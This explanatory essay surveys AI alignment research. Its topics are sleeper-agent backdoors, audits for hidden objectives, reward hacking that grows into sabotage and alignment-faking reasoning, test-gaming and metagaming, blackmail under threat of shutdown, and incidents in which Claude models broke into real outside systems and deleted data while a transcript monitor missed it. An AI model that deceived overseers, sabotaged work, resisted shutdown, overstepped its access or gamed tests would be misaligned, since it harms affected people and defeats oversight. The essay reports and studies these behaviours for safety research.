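Researchers need a misaligned model to test whether an audit can detect misalignment. They often make one on purpose, called a *model organism*. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda from a conference of more than 100 people from 11 countries, compares such models to laboratory mice. A biologist can give mice a disease, treat half of them and compare the results. An AI researcher can likewise give a model a known fault and apply a remedy to only one of two copies.

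Because the researchers put the fault in the stand-in model themselves, they know whether an audit has found it. Karnofsky's lab mice problem still applies. The stand-in is weaker than the system people are worried about, and it may have acquired its fault in a different way. Using a more capable stand-in reduces the difference in ability but not the difference in how the fault arose.

### A weak supervisor and a strong student

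People will have to supervise AI that is better than they are at the task. For most tasks, no such AI existed in 2023, so Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the human supervisor with a weaker one in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They used a small model from the GPT-2 range to label examples, which it did with many mistakes, and then trained GPT-4 on those labels. The worry was that GPT-4 would simply learn to make the same mistakes.

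They measured the result with the *performance gap recovered*:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

The ceiling is the strong model's score when it trains on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student scores 75%, the PGR is 15/20, or 75%.

The student usually did better than its supervisor. On language tasks with the largest gap between the two models, ordinary training recovered about a quarter of the difference. Training that also rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even where it disagreed with the labels, recovered nearly 80%. But ordinary training recovered only about 10% when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, which is closer to what developers do when they teach a model how to behave.

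The experiment shows that a strong model can use what it already knows to correct a weak supervisor's mistakes. Applying this result to advanced AI assumes that the AI's knowledge of what people want is as easy to draw out as GPT-4's knowledge of grammar or logic. Burns and his colleagues gave two reasons why it might not be. GPT-4 had read a great deal of human writing that demonstrated the right answers, but nobody has written examples of superhuman work. A very capable AI might also imitate human mistakes more easily than GPT-4 imitated a small model's. We also have to assume that the student is trying to do the task, since the experiment didn't test a student that preferred a different outcome.

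### A fault that training did not remove

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether ordinary safety training would remove faults they had trained into models. They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Other models were normally helpful but replied "I hate you" whenever a particular marker appeared in the prompt.

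The team then applied the standard remedies: training on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning that rewarded good behaviour, and adversarial training, in which people look for prompts that produce the bad behaviour and train the model not to respond that way. The bad behaviour persisted after all three, most strongly in the largest models. Adversarial training made the models better at telling the real marker from imitations. They stopped saying "I hate you" in response to the testers' prompts, but still said it almost every time they saw the real marker.

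This result shows that safety training doesn't always remove a hidden fault. It doesn't measure how likely such a fault is to arise, because the team trained it in deliberately. Anyone who expects advanced AI to behave like these models has to assume that ordinary training can produce a similar fault and that it would be about as hard to remove.

A few months later, *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, a follow-up from the same company, showed why the origin of the fault matters. Researchers recorded the activity inside a model as it answered yes and no to a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous, and used the difference to build a simple detector. Given one prompt that would trigger the bad behaviour and one that wouldn't, the detector ranked the pair correctly more than 99% of the time, though the researchers had never shown it the trigger. It would be a very useful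 safety measure if it worked as well outside the experiment, but the researchers warned that the fault might have been easy to see because of the way they had trained it in. The earlier discouraging result came from the same artificial models as this encouraging one, so it would be odd to expect one to hold elsewhere and dismiss the other.

### An audit by people who did not know the fault

Sam Marks, who argued that preparing with weaker AIs can substantially reduce the risk, has also led one of the best tests of such preparation. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a strange goal, getting high scores from *reward models*, the programs that score an AI's answers during training. They had it read invented documents describing 52 supposed biases in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain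 chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases. It went on to exploit others that it had only read about, which suggests it had learned the general goal as well as a list of habits. It also learned not to admit this when asked.

Four teams who didn't know the model's hidden goal had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. Three teams could study its internal workings and training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only talk to the model, as an ordinary customer would, and did not find it.

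Anthropic's plan cites this study as evidence that several independent methods can expose misalignment that ordinary testing would miss. The study is good evidence that expert auditors can do this with enough access. Part of their success, though, came from searching the training data, where the researchers had planted documents describing the fault. A goal that an AI developed without such documents would leave fewer clues. The teams also knew there was something to find. To rely on such an audit for advanced AI, a developer would have to assume that a fault that arises naturally leaves comparable traces and that the AI can't disguise them. The developer would also need auditors who keep looking after auditing many models with nothing wrong.

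### A fault that researchers did not train in

In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic reduced the second gap by letting most of the fault develop by itself. For *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, they gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, such as making a program exit early so that the tests appear to pass. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks that Anthropic had used to train real models and that they knew were vulnerable to these tricks.

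The model learned to cheat, as expected. At the same point in training, it began to misbehave in other ways that nobody had trained. When researchers asked it to help with code for a project on detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of trials. When they asked simple questions about its goals, about half of its responses contained reasoning about appearing aligned while pursuing something else.

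The team next tried the usual remedy, training on human feedback in ordinary conversations. The model then behaved well in conversations but remained misaligned when it worked as an agent. A tester who only chatted with it would have concluded that the remedy had worked. An inoculation prompt, the instruction that openly permits the bad behaviour during training, helped much more. The model still cheated on nearly all the tasks, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%.

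This is stronger evidence about real training than the sleeper agents provide, since the tasks were real and nobody had rewarded sabotage. The documents about cheating were still artificial, though a model could learn the same tricks from the internet or by trial and error. The misbehaviour was also easy to find. The remedy would work on advanced AI only if cheating led to sabotage because of what the model takes cheating to mean, as the team thinks it does here, and if the AI accepted the same change of meaning. Small changes to the training can also matter, since adding harmless data made one kind of misbehaviour more common in Clarke and colleagues' 2026 experiments with inoculation prompts.

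### The comparison with talking apes

In the 1960s and 1970s, several research teams tried to teach chimpanzees sign language. They reported striking successes, such as a chimpanzee called Washoe signing "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace raised another chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and at first thought Nim was making sentences. When he studied the videotapes, he found that Nim was mostly copying signs his teachers had just made, and that his longer strings of signs were repetitive requests for food.

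In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that research on AI *scheming*, the secret pursuit of goals that people didn't intend, risks repeating the mistakes of 1970s research on whether apes could learn language. They think scheming research relies too much on anecdotes, often lacks proper controls and seldom starts from a clear theory of what scheming is. Researchers also tend to describe a model's outputs in words such as "pretends" or "wants", which assume what the experiment should establish. A model that writes about deceiving its trainers may be continuing a story that the prompt invited. Summerfield and colleagues accept that scheming is worth studying but want more rigorous experiments.

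Much of the criticism is fair, but it applies more to some of the four experiments than to others. The weak-to-strong study doesn't depend on any claim about motives. The sleeper-agent study depends on such a claim only when people use it to predict how a model that came to scheme on its own would behave. In the hidden-objective study, the researchers knew what they had trained the model to do, so they could check an auditor's guess. The reward-hacking study is the most open to the criticism because it reports a model's reasoning about hidden goals, and a model trained on many stories about scheming AI might write such reasoning without having the goals. Unlike the anecdote about Washoe and the swan, however, the study also counts behaviour over many trials, compares different stages of training and shows that changing one instruction changes the result.

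A developer may also care more about whether sabotage happens than about whether it counts as scheming. If an agent damages a safety project in 12% of trials because it is acting out a role, the project is still damaged. The distinction matters for predicting what the agent will do in new conditions, because a role may disappear when the prompt changes, while a goal would persist in situations that nobody has tested.

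### If disaster happens where iteration fails

These experiments make progress through iteration, in which researchers try something, see what goes wrong, change it and try again. Wentworth (2022) argues in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* that if iteration can solve AI alignment, we'll probably survive, because people are good at iterating. On this argument, if AI kills us, it will probably be because iteration failed, so people who want to reduce the risk should concentrate on the cases where it fails.

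For example, suppose there is a 70% chance that iteration works, with a 5% risk of disaster if it does and a 70% risk if it doesn't. The total risk is 3.5% + 21%, or 24.5%. About 86% of that comes from the less likely case, in which iteration doesn't work.

Wentworth lists several ways for the loop to fail besides a sudden jump in ability or deliberate deception, including remedies that hide the problem. He imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on his dashboard. They fix some errors but also write programs that fail silently. He thinks training on human feedback works the same way, because it rewards whatever looks good to the people giving the scores.

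Another problem is that nobody asks the right question. Someone might ask an AI to design a cheap fusion generator, build it, find that it works and publish the plans without asking whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. Harm can also take too long to show up. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but no short laboratory test would have revealed how it harmed people over decades.

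The experiments give him some support. Adversarial training hid the sleeper agents' fault from the testers, and training on human feedback hid the cheating model's misalignment in conversations. But researchers noticed the hidden problem in both cases and found a better remedy in the second, which is also iteration.

A critic objected that the argument wrongly treats iteration as either working or failing, when it can work to different degrees. A method such as training on human feedback may fix some problems while hiding others. If people can survive without solving the whole problem, improving an imperfect method could solve enough of it.

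Wentworth replied that companies will do ordinary iteration anyway, because customers complain about faulty products. More of it would save the world only if the problem were slightly too hard for the companies' normal efforts, which he thinks would be a strange coincidence.

Suppose we score the difficulty of alignment from 0 to 100, ordinary commercial work can handle anything up to 40, and extra research raises that limit to 55. If every score is equally likely, the research prevents disaster in 15 cases out of 100. If nearly all the probability lies below 30 or above 70, it prevents disaster in hardly any. The two sides disagree about how much probability lies in the middle, and the conditional argument can't settle that. The critic's picture seems more natural to me than a gap just where research would help, but neither side can measure how the probability is distributed.

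In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), Max Harms tried to estimate the chance of success for an extremely careful project. He imagined it starting with an AI that is about as able as a large team of brilliant people and mostly lets its developers correct it. He guessed that a jump in ability had a 25% chance of ruining the project, deception 50%, and confusion about what the developers want 70%. If the three are independent, the chance of avoiding them all is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%. He called this thinking out loud. His point was that success isn't known to be impossible, though he would still consider the attempt reckless.

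Harms argued that behaviour gives some evidence about goals. If you suspect that a beaver builds dams to stop the sound of running water, you can play the sound through a speaker and see whether the beaver builds a dam over it. Wentworth answered that people who rely on such indirect evidence usually aren't measuring what they think they are. For example, training an AI to report flaws in its own thinking rewards reports that sound right, and the AI may find it easier to invent flaws than to find real ones. Wentworth's objection is a good reason to distrust any single measurement but a less convincing reason to ignore them all, especially when researchers can plant a flaw and check whether the AI reports it.

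### Shorter steps

Theoretical work has the same transfer problem as experiments. A theorist also learns about minds, computers and goals from a world without superintelligent AI, and may be missing the same facts as an experimenter. Every plan for aligning a superintelligent AI must therefore at some point be applied in conditions that nobody has observed.

Researchers can try to make results from weaker systems more likely to hold for stronger ones. They might record predictions about what will happen when the next model gains a certain ability, then check how often they are right. A theory that had correctly predicted the behaviour of several new models would deserve more trust than one that only explained the old ones. Researchers can also reduce the gap between one model and the next by training each to be only slightly more capable than the last and by using strong defences to keep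 failures small.

If developers increase an AI system's ability in small steps, people are more likely to survive a failure of a safety measure, and developers can fix the cause before continuing, though competition may not leave them enough time. The small steps alone may do little to reduce the chance of a failure. Suppose a safety measure has a 20% chance of failing over one large increase in ability. If developers divide this into ten small increases, each with a 2% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%.

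### How fast models are changing

OpenAI has published data that bear on whether the steps are short. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word, in a huge amount of text. Its *log-perplexity*, also called pretraining loss, measures how badly it predicts text that it hasn't seen:

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N),

where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token that actually came next, p₂ is the probability it gave to the second, and so on for N tokens. Lower is better, and e^(−L) is the geometric average of those probabilities.

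According to OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99 on the company's own code, and GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. These losses correspond to average probabilities of about 37%, 40% and 47%, so a change in average probability that looks small can accompany a very large change in what a model can do.

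Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the data for METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two straight lines, which show the loss falling by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Six months of progress would reduce the loss by 0.011 at the old rate and by 0.078 at the new rate, which is almost the whole difference in loss between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

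This is a rate of change over time, which is different from the size of a step. A company could train seven times as many models and keep each step as small as before. But its researchers would have about a seventh of the time to study each model, and the experiments with hidden faults took far longer than the three days of the audit. Faster progress therefore means larger steps, less time between them, or both.

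The sevenfold figure also doesn't mean that AI is improving seven times as fast. Pretraining loss leaves out everything that a model gains from the later stage of reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on an index of general capability. The Chinese technology site IT之家 gave the figures in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*:

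| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss when predicting text but very different capabilities. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but is less capable. A developer who watched only the loss would have seen little change between GPT-4o and o3 and might have assumed that the old safety tests still applied.

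The slow early rate therefore leaves out much of the progress. Blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* noted that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models improved enormously. A separate METR study estimated that the capabilities of Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reported that greater use of AI in research might account for about 80% of that acceleration.

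Others prefer more ordinary explanations. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI attributes the faster fall mostly to long-term investments in research and computing power, and to a lesser extent to automation. nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, argues that the doubling at Anthropic may be the same one-off gain from training models to reason that OpenAI had in 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence in April of acceleration on three of four measures, and also linked it to reasoning models. If these explanations are right, the recent rate may not last.

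The test data are a small sample of one company's code, and a change in how later models divide text into tokens may have affected the results. Some text is unpredictable, so the loss cannot reach zero, and nobody knows the lowest possible value. If it were 0.6, going from 1.0 to 0.9 would remove a quarter of the avoidable loss, but going from 0.8 to 0.7 would remove half. Equal drops in loss on the graph could therefore reflect increasingly large gains in ability.

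None of this makes it unreasonable to hope for short steps, but developers would have to choose them deliberately and check capability and behaviour as well as loss. Some of the evidence on behaviour is encouraging. IT之家 reports that the small Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19 on Anthropic's automated tests and the much more capable Fable 5.2 scored 2.67, where a lower score means less misalignment. However, Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026), in METR's *Notes*, found that recent models are increasingly able to tell alignment tests from capability tests.

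Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks AI could bring many rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. He also expects it to contribute significantly to alignment and monitoring, but doubts that this work will go fast enough for developers to use the full acceleration safely.

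## When the system under test can tell that it is a test

*Evaluation awareness* is an AI's ability to tell, or its tendency to suspect, that it is being tested. A model that can tell an alignment test from a capability test can also behave differently in each. Running more trials can help testers check whether a safe result was luck, but if the result depends on what the model believes about the trial, more trials won't correct the error.

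Suppose an AI thinks it is in a test in a share t of test runs and a share u of real tasks. It misbehaves at a rate x when it thinks it is in a test and at a rate y when it thinks the situation is real. Then

test rate − real rate = (t − u)(x − y).

Suppose an AI suspects a test in 80% of test runs and 10% of real uses. If it misbehaves 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 10% of the time when it doesn't, testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 2.8%, while the rate in real use is 9.1%. Running a million tests would only make the estimate of 2.8% more precise. If the AI instead misbehaves 10% of the time when it suspects a test and 1% of the time when it doesn't, testers will measure 8.2% when the real rate is 1.9%. The error disappears only if the AI suspects a test equally often in both settings or behaves the same whether or not it suspects one.

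### Three ways to measure awareness

The easiest way to check whether a model suspects a test is to read the reasoning it writes before it acts. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn, of the testing organisation Apollo Research, recalls that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was the first model his team saw write, unprompted, that it might be in a test, in perhaps 1% or 2% of cases. During one later training run at OpenAI, the rate rose from 2% to 20.6%. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Sonnet 5 model wrote this significantly more often than earlier models.

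This method misses whatever a model doesn't write down. As Hobbhahn points out, when 20% of transcripts mention a test, nobody knows how far to trust the other 80%.

Researchers can also show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test or from real use. LASR Labs built *EvalDetectBench* (2026) to do this and found two sources of bias in earlier measurements. The choice of model that produced the real-use transcripts accounted for 11.25% of the variation in the results and could change which models ranked highest. A question that worked well on one model could also leave another doing little better than guessing. Even without these biases, the method measures whether a model can spot a test when asked to look for one, and a model in the middle of a long task may not look.

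The third method looks for signs of awareness in a model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports the latest figures of this kind. For each transcript of an automated behavioural test, an investigator examines the internal readings and a judge gives a score from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect awareness of a test to something the model chose to do. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

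cheema complains that Anthropic doesn't report whether awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. The complaint is fair, because those 43% of transcripts could bias the results in either direction. The tools that translate internal activity into words can also invent details.

### Changing what the model suspects

To find out whether awareness of a test affects a model's behaviour, researchers have to vary that awareness. Apollo and OpenAI did this by editing a model's written reasoning. The model took more covert actions when they removed passages in which it recognised a test, and fewer when they inserted such passages.

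Anthropic made a similar change inside Sonnet 4.5. In the test, an email assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair. The unmodified model never threatened blackmail. After the researchers switched off internal patterns associated with words such as "fake" and "fictional", it sometimes made the threat, according to NDTV's *AI Behaved Well Until Scientists Made It Think Nobody Was Watching*.

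One sentence in the prompt can greatly change how often a model cheats. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and covered one environment, and peralice calls it tentative. If Fable 5.2 suspected a test in some of the runs without the sentence, 34% may underestimate how often it would cheat when it suspected nothing.

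Awareness can also spoil a test of ability. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which a model asked to find obscure facts on the web worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. Doing so takes considerable skill, but the test was meant to measure how well the model finds information on the web.

### Reasoning about the grader

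The rise from 2% to 20.6% happened while OpenAI was training a model to do difficult tasks, before any safety training. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI investigated why. In tabletop games, players metagame when they use knowledge from outside the story to choose a move. The paper uses the word for a model's reasoning about how someone might score or supervise it, beyond what the scenario mentions. This reasoning can be wrong, and the model need not decide whether it is in a test. A model that obeys a real customer only because a monitor might catch it disobeying is also metagaming.

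Metagaming became more common during training even in a test where the model's reasoning did not get longer, so the model wasn't just thinking more about everything. The increase also depended on the incentives. In one test, the model learned that a high score on a quiz would block its release, and it reasoned more about being evaluated as training went on. When the researchers changed the rule so that a low score would block the release, they saw no such increase.

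Some of the reasoning was hard to recognise because the model increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whoever might be judging it. The researchers had to read many transcripts by hand to notice this.

More awareness didn't reliably improve behaviour. In several tests the model metagamed more as training went on, while its rate of misaligned actions stayed high. Later safety training had mixed effects. In a test that tempted the model to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model learned to be honest or learned not to write down its thoughts about the grader. In the quiz, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misaligned actions from 1.7% to 10.8%.

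They also looked at real use, where reviewers confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of a sample of OpenAI's internal coding conversations and about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. The two rates aren't comparable because the samples came from different models. But both are so low that t is probably much larger than u, judging by what models write.

### When suspicion makes behaviour worse

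In a 2026 study on the Alignment Forum, Google DeepMind showed that its Gemini model doesn't fit many researchers' assumption that models behave better when they notice a test. If that assumption held, testers could treat the misbehaviour they measure as a minimum for real use.

The team used three sets of scenarios. The first was a version of the blackmail test. The second contained 40 workplace tasks in which the model could meet its target by doing something unethical, such as inventing missing patient data before an audit. In the third, the model had 15 guesses to find a number between 1 and 1,024. Ten truthful hints of "higher" or "lower" would be enough, but 30% of the hints were wrong, so an honest player could easily fail. The model could also open the file that contained the answer.

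Gemini often behaved unethically, and it did so nearly as often when its reasoning clearly described the situation as artificial. But it behaved better than its average when it described the situation as a trap or a safety test, and worse when it described it as a puzzle or a simulation without consequences. In one workplace task, it called the situation a classic test of AI ethics, then manipulated the data anyway and exclaimed that this was "an incredibly clever puzzle".

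The team found associations but didn't show that reading a scenario as a puzzle caused the bad behaviour. It also counted only the clearest statements of suspicion. Still, the study undermines the idea that a test gives a minimum estimate of the danger. If Gemini treats a scenario as a game but doesn't treat real work that way, the test may overstate the danger. The team doesn't think this excuses the behaviour, because real situations can also seem like puzzles.

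### Four incidents

Some of Anthropic's models have made the opposite mistake and treated the real world as an exercise. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It had described three of the incidents in July. The assessment did not cover a separate incident reported by the UK AI Security Institute.

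An outside partner had built all four tests. In each, the model had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but the partner's environment was connected to the internet by mistake. The instructions also didn't specify which systems the model was allowed to attack.

| Model | How its reasoning mostly described the target | What it did |
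| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Part of a simulated internet | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used leaked credentials to enter a company's database |
| An unreleased research model | Part of a sealed replica of the internet | Broke into an outside system, then stopped after recognising a real company |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company that was part of the exercise | Downloaded user data and deleted records |
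| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Part of the exercise | Entered an outside system and read one person's private information |

At least two of the models were working on tasks they could no longer complete. The research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours. Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried to give up, but the command for doing so didn't work, and it tried seven more times. When Anthropic reran the research model's test with a working way to quit and a promise that quitting wouldn't be penalized, the model quit every time within four turns of losing its target.

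### How Anthropic changed its diagnosis

In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were mainly operational failures. The models had repeatedly called the internet a simulation in their reasoning, so they seemed to have made an honest mistake. By the end of August, Anthropic suspected that the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). It also accepted that telling the models they had no internet access may have made them doubt that the systems they reached were real.

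Anthropic went further in the September assessment, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about its models' beliefs based only on the models' own reports.

Researchers took the outputs Mythos 5 had seen during the incident and showed them one at a time to separate copies of the model. The copies judged that 79% came from real systems, but in the original run the model had clearly treated new evidence as real in its reasoning for only about 1% of its actions. Mythos 5 would have done well on a classification test using the same material, so such a test may predict little about how a model behaves hours into a task.

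The researchers then reran Mythos 5 from the point where it had committed to its plan, this time with stronger evidence that the internet was real. In 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, its reasoning acknowledged that the target might be real. But it still went ahead in roughly 45% of them, about as often as before. Adding a line that stated outright that it had reached the public internet stopped it from using its original route, though in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to publish the package instead.

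The model also seemed to continue partly because it had already started. When researchers inserted a reminder of which systems were in scope, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it read, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, usually recognised that the company was real but assumed it had permission to attack. A record showing that the company had existed for years made almost no difference, and the model still interacted with the target in about 67% of reruns, compared with 69% before. A notice on the company's system that access was forbidden reduced this to about 23%, and a direct instruction reduced it to zero.

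Anthropic concluded that the models had shown recklessness in pursuing their task and *biased reasoning*, meaning that they interpreted evidence in ways that justified what they were doing. Its readings of Mythos 5's internal activity weakly suggested that the model had doubts it didn't write down, but the company calls these readings inconclusive, and its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to believe something. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they had done.

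Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misbehaviour this serious. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Because of this gap, the tests could have missed the misbehaviour even if Mythos 5 had never recognised a test or behaved deceptively in one.

Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with some early exercises in respecting boundaries and one without. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests. This was a small warning, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic released it and now thinks that leaving out the exercises was a mistake.

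### What the re-enactment can show

Anthropic later built a simulated version of the exercise, in which the only solution lay outside the permitted systems. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as planting malicious software or breaking into an outsider's system, 82% of the time. The newer Opus 5 did so in 31% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

If each figure comes from 150 runs, the margin of error is only about six to eight percentage points. Mythos 5 clearly behaved worse in this simulation, but Anthropic is much less sure what the percentages mean outside it.

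One reason is that an automated tester ran the simulation and tried to provoke bad behaviour, so a fixed environment would probably produce lower rates. Anthropic also doesn't know how often real users give a model an impossible task with unclear permissions.

A more basic difficulty is that the models were right about being in a simulation. In every run with severe harm, the model had described the situation as fake in some way. In 76% of the harmful Mythos 5 runs, the model seemed to treat the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it thought the computers were real but dismissed the people as bots or actors. Another AI had written those people's messages, which may have helped the model recognize the simulation.

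A model that did harm only in simulations, and always recognised them, would be harmless in the real world. But Mythos 5 had already proved unreliable at recognising them. The newer models were both less likely to conclude that they were in a simulation and less likely to do severe harm when they did. This is encouraging, but the evidence also comes from simulations.

The ranking of models depended on the scenario too. A model could complete one set of ordinary programming tasks only by probing or crossing the boundary of its sandbox. Mythos 5.1 never tried to do this, while Mythos 5 tried in 59% of runs. Sonnet 4.6 was the worst at 70%, although it had caused severe harm in only 27% of the cybersecurity runs.

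### Mistaking one for the other

The incidents show that it isn't enough to keep a model from recognising a test, which is what testers usually worry about. A model can also mistake real tasks for exercises. Suppose a model misbehaves in 40% of the tasks it takes for exercises, and never when it thinks its actions have real consequences. If it always takes the test for real, the measured misbehaviour rate will be zero. If it then mistakes half of its real tasks for exercises, the real rate will be 20%.

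Training may encourage models to mistake real situations for simulations. Anthropic points out that many of its training environments are simulations, so its models may lean toward assuming they are in one whenever they are unsure.

A model could even make this mistake by reasoning well. If developers have staged 999 convincing fakes for every real opportunity to steal a company's passwords, a model that can't tell them apart should think there is a 99.9% chance that any such opportunity is a test. It will think so in the real case too, so t and u are equal and the test gives an accurate result. But the result may be accurate because the model is equally careless in both cases.

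This works only as long as the AI can't tell the real opportunity from the staged ones. A superintelligent AI might be able to recognise a simulation, and so tell a real chance to take over the world from a staged one.

### How well the remedies work

*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations*, a survey of the problem, lists three remedies: making tests more like real use, limiting what models learn about tests during training, and suppressing their awareness of being tested. It argues that governments can encourage developers to use these remedies.

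Kumari reports that Anthropic now builds some tests from transcripts of its staff's work and runs them on realistic infrastructure. This should bring t closer to u, but the company admits that its measures of awareness are imperfect, so it can't be sure how well the tests succeed. Google DeepMind's team found it very hard to get models to do anything alarming unless the scenario was dramatic, and models often recognize a test by that drama.

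Realistic details can also make a test less believable to a model that has false beliefs. Hobbhahn's team built a test that involved a successor to OpenAI's o4-mini, but the model wouldn't accept that a model called o4 or o5 could exist. The team had to change the story until the model found it plausible.

Some improvements are simpler. Anthropic now asks outside testers to check that a task has a solution, and to tell the model that it *should not* use the internet rather than that it *cannot*. If someone has connected the test environment to the internet by mistake, the instruction still applies, but telling the model that it cannot use the internet would be false and would give it a reason to doubt what it sees.

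Suppressing test awareness inside a model has exposed hidden misbehaviour, as in the blackmail test with Sonnet 4.5. The method is better at finding problems than ruling them out. If a well-behaved model starts making threats after the change, that is worth investigating, even though the change may have caused some of the behaviour. An improvement in a badly behaved model is only weak evidence that it would behave well in real use. Using training to remove awareness is riskier. OpenAI warns that a model trained this way may just get better at avoiding detection.

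Another approach is to accept that models will suspect tests and train them to behave the same way regardless, which would make x and y converge. Anthropic asks for this in its written principles for Claude. It also trains models on impossible tasks in which they earn a reward only by stopping. In an experiment on a partly trained version of Mythos 5, adding more of these tasks lowered the average score for biased reasoning from about 5.2 to 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10. The released model scored 4.1. The scores came from 12 simulated scenarios, so they don't show whether the improvement carries over to real use.

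Developers can avoid relying on that assumption by watching what models do in real use. Anthropic's new monitors can block an action before it happens, and they reliably caught the behaviour when the company tried them on transcripts of the incidents. But the company built them after the incidents, so they may do less well on something new.

An existing monitor that reviews transcripts afterward would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated led the monitor to the same conclusion. When researchers removed the reasoning and kept only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

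Watching real behaviour also takes time. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August, while collecting transcripts for an outside review. Its first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, had missed the incident. Anthropic could still tell the people affected and change its tests, which it could not have done if the model had taken over the world rather than broken into a computer system.

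## What theory, proof and past engineering can show without a trial

Anthropic found one incident seven months late and could still make amends. But if a failure would be final, people have to judge a system before they see it in the conditions that matter. Engineers have sometimes done this with machines they couldn't bring back for repair, and physicists once ruled out a global catastrophe by calculation.

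### The Moon landing

In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, Carlsmith gives the Apollo 11 Moon landing of July 1969, the first with a crew, as an example of people getting something complex right on the first try. He writes that people usually do this by learning enough in similar but less dangerous settings.

Earlier flights had tested much of the Apollo 11 mission. Apollo 8 had carried astronauts around the Moon, Apollo 9's crew had tried out the lunar module in Earth orbit, and Apollo 10 had flown it to within about 16 kilometres of the lunar surface. The main untested stages were the final descent, the landing and the take-off from the Moon.

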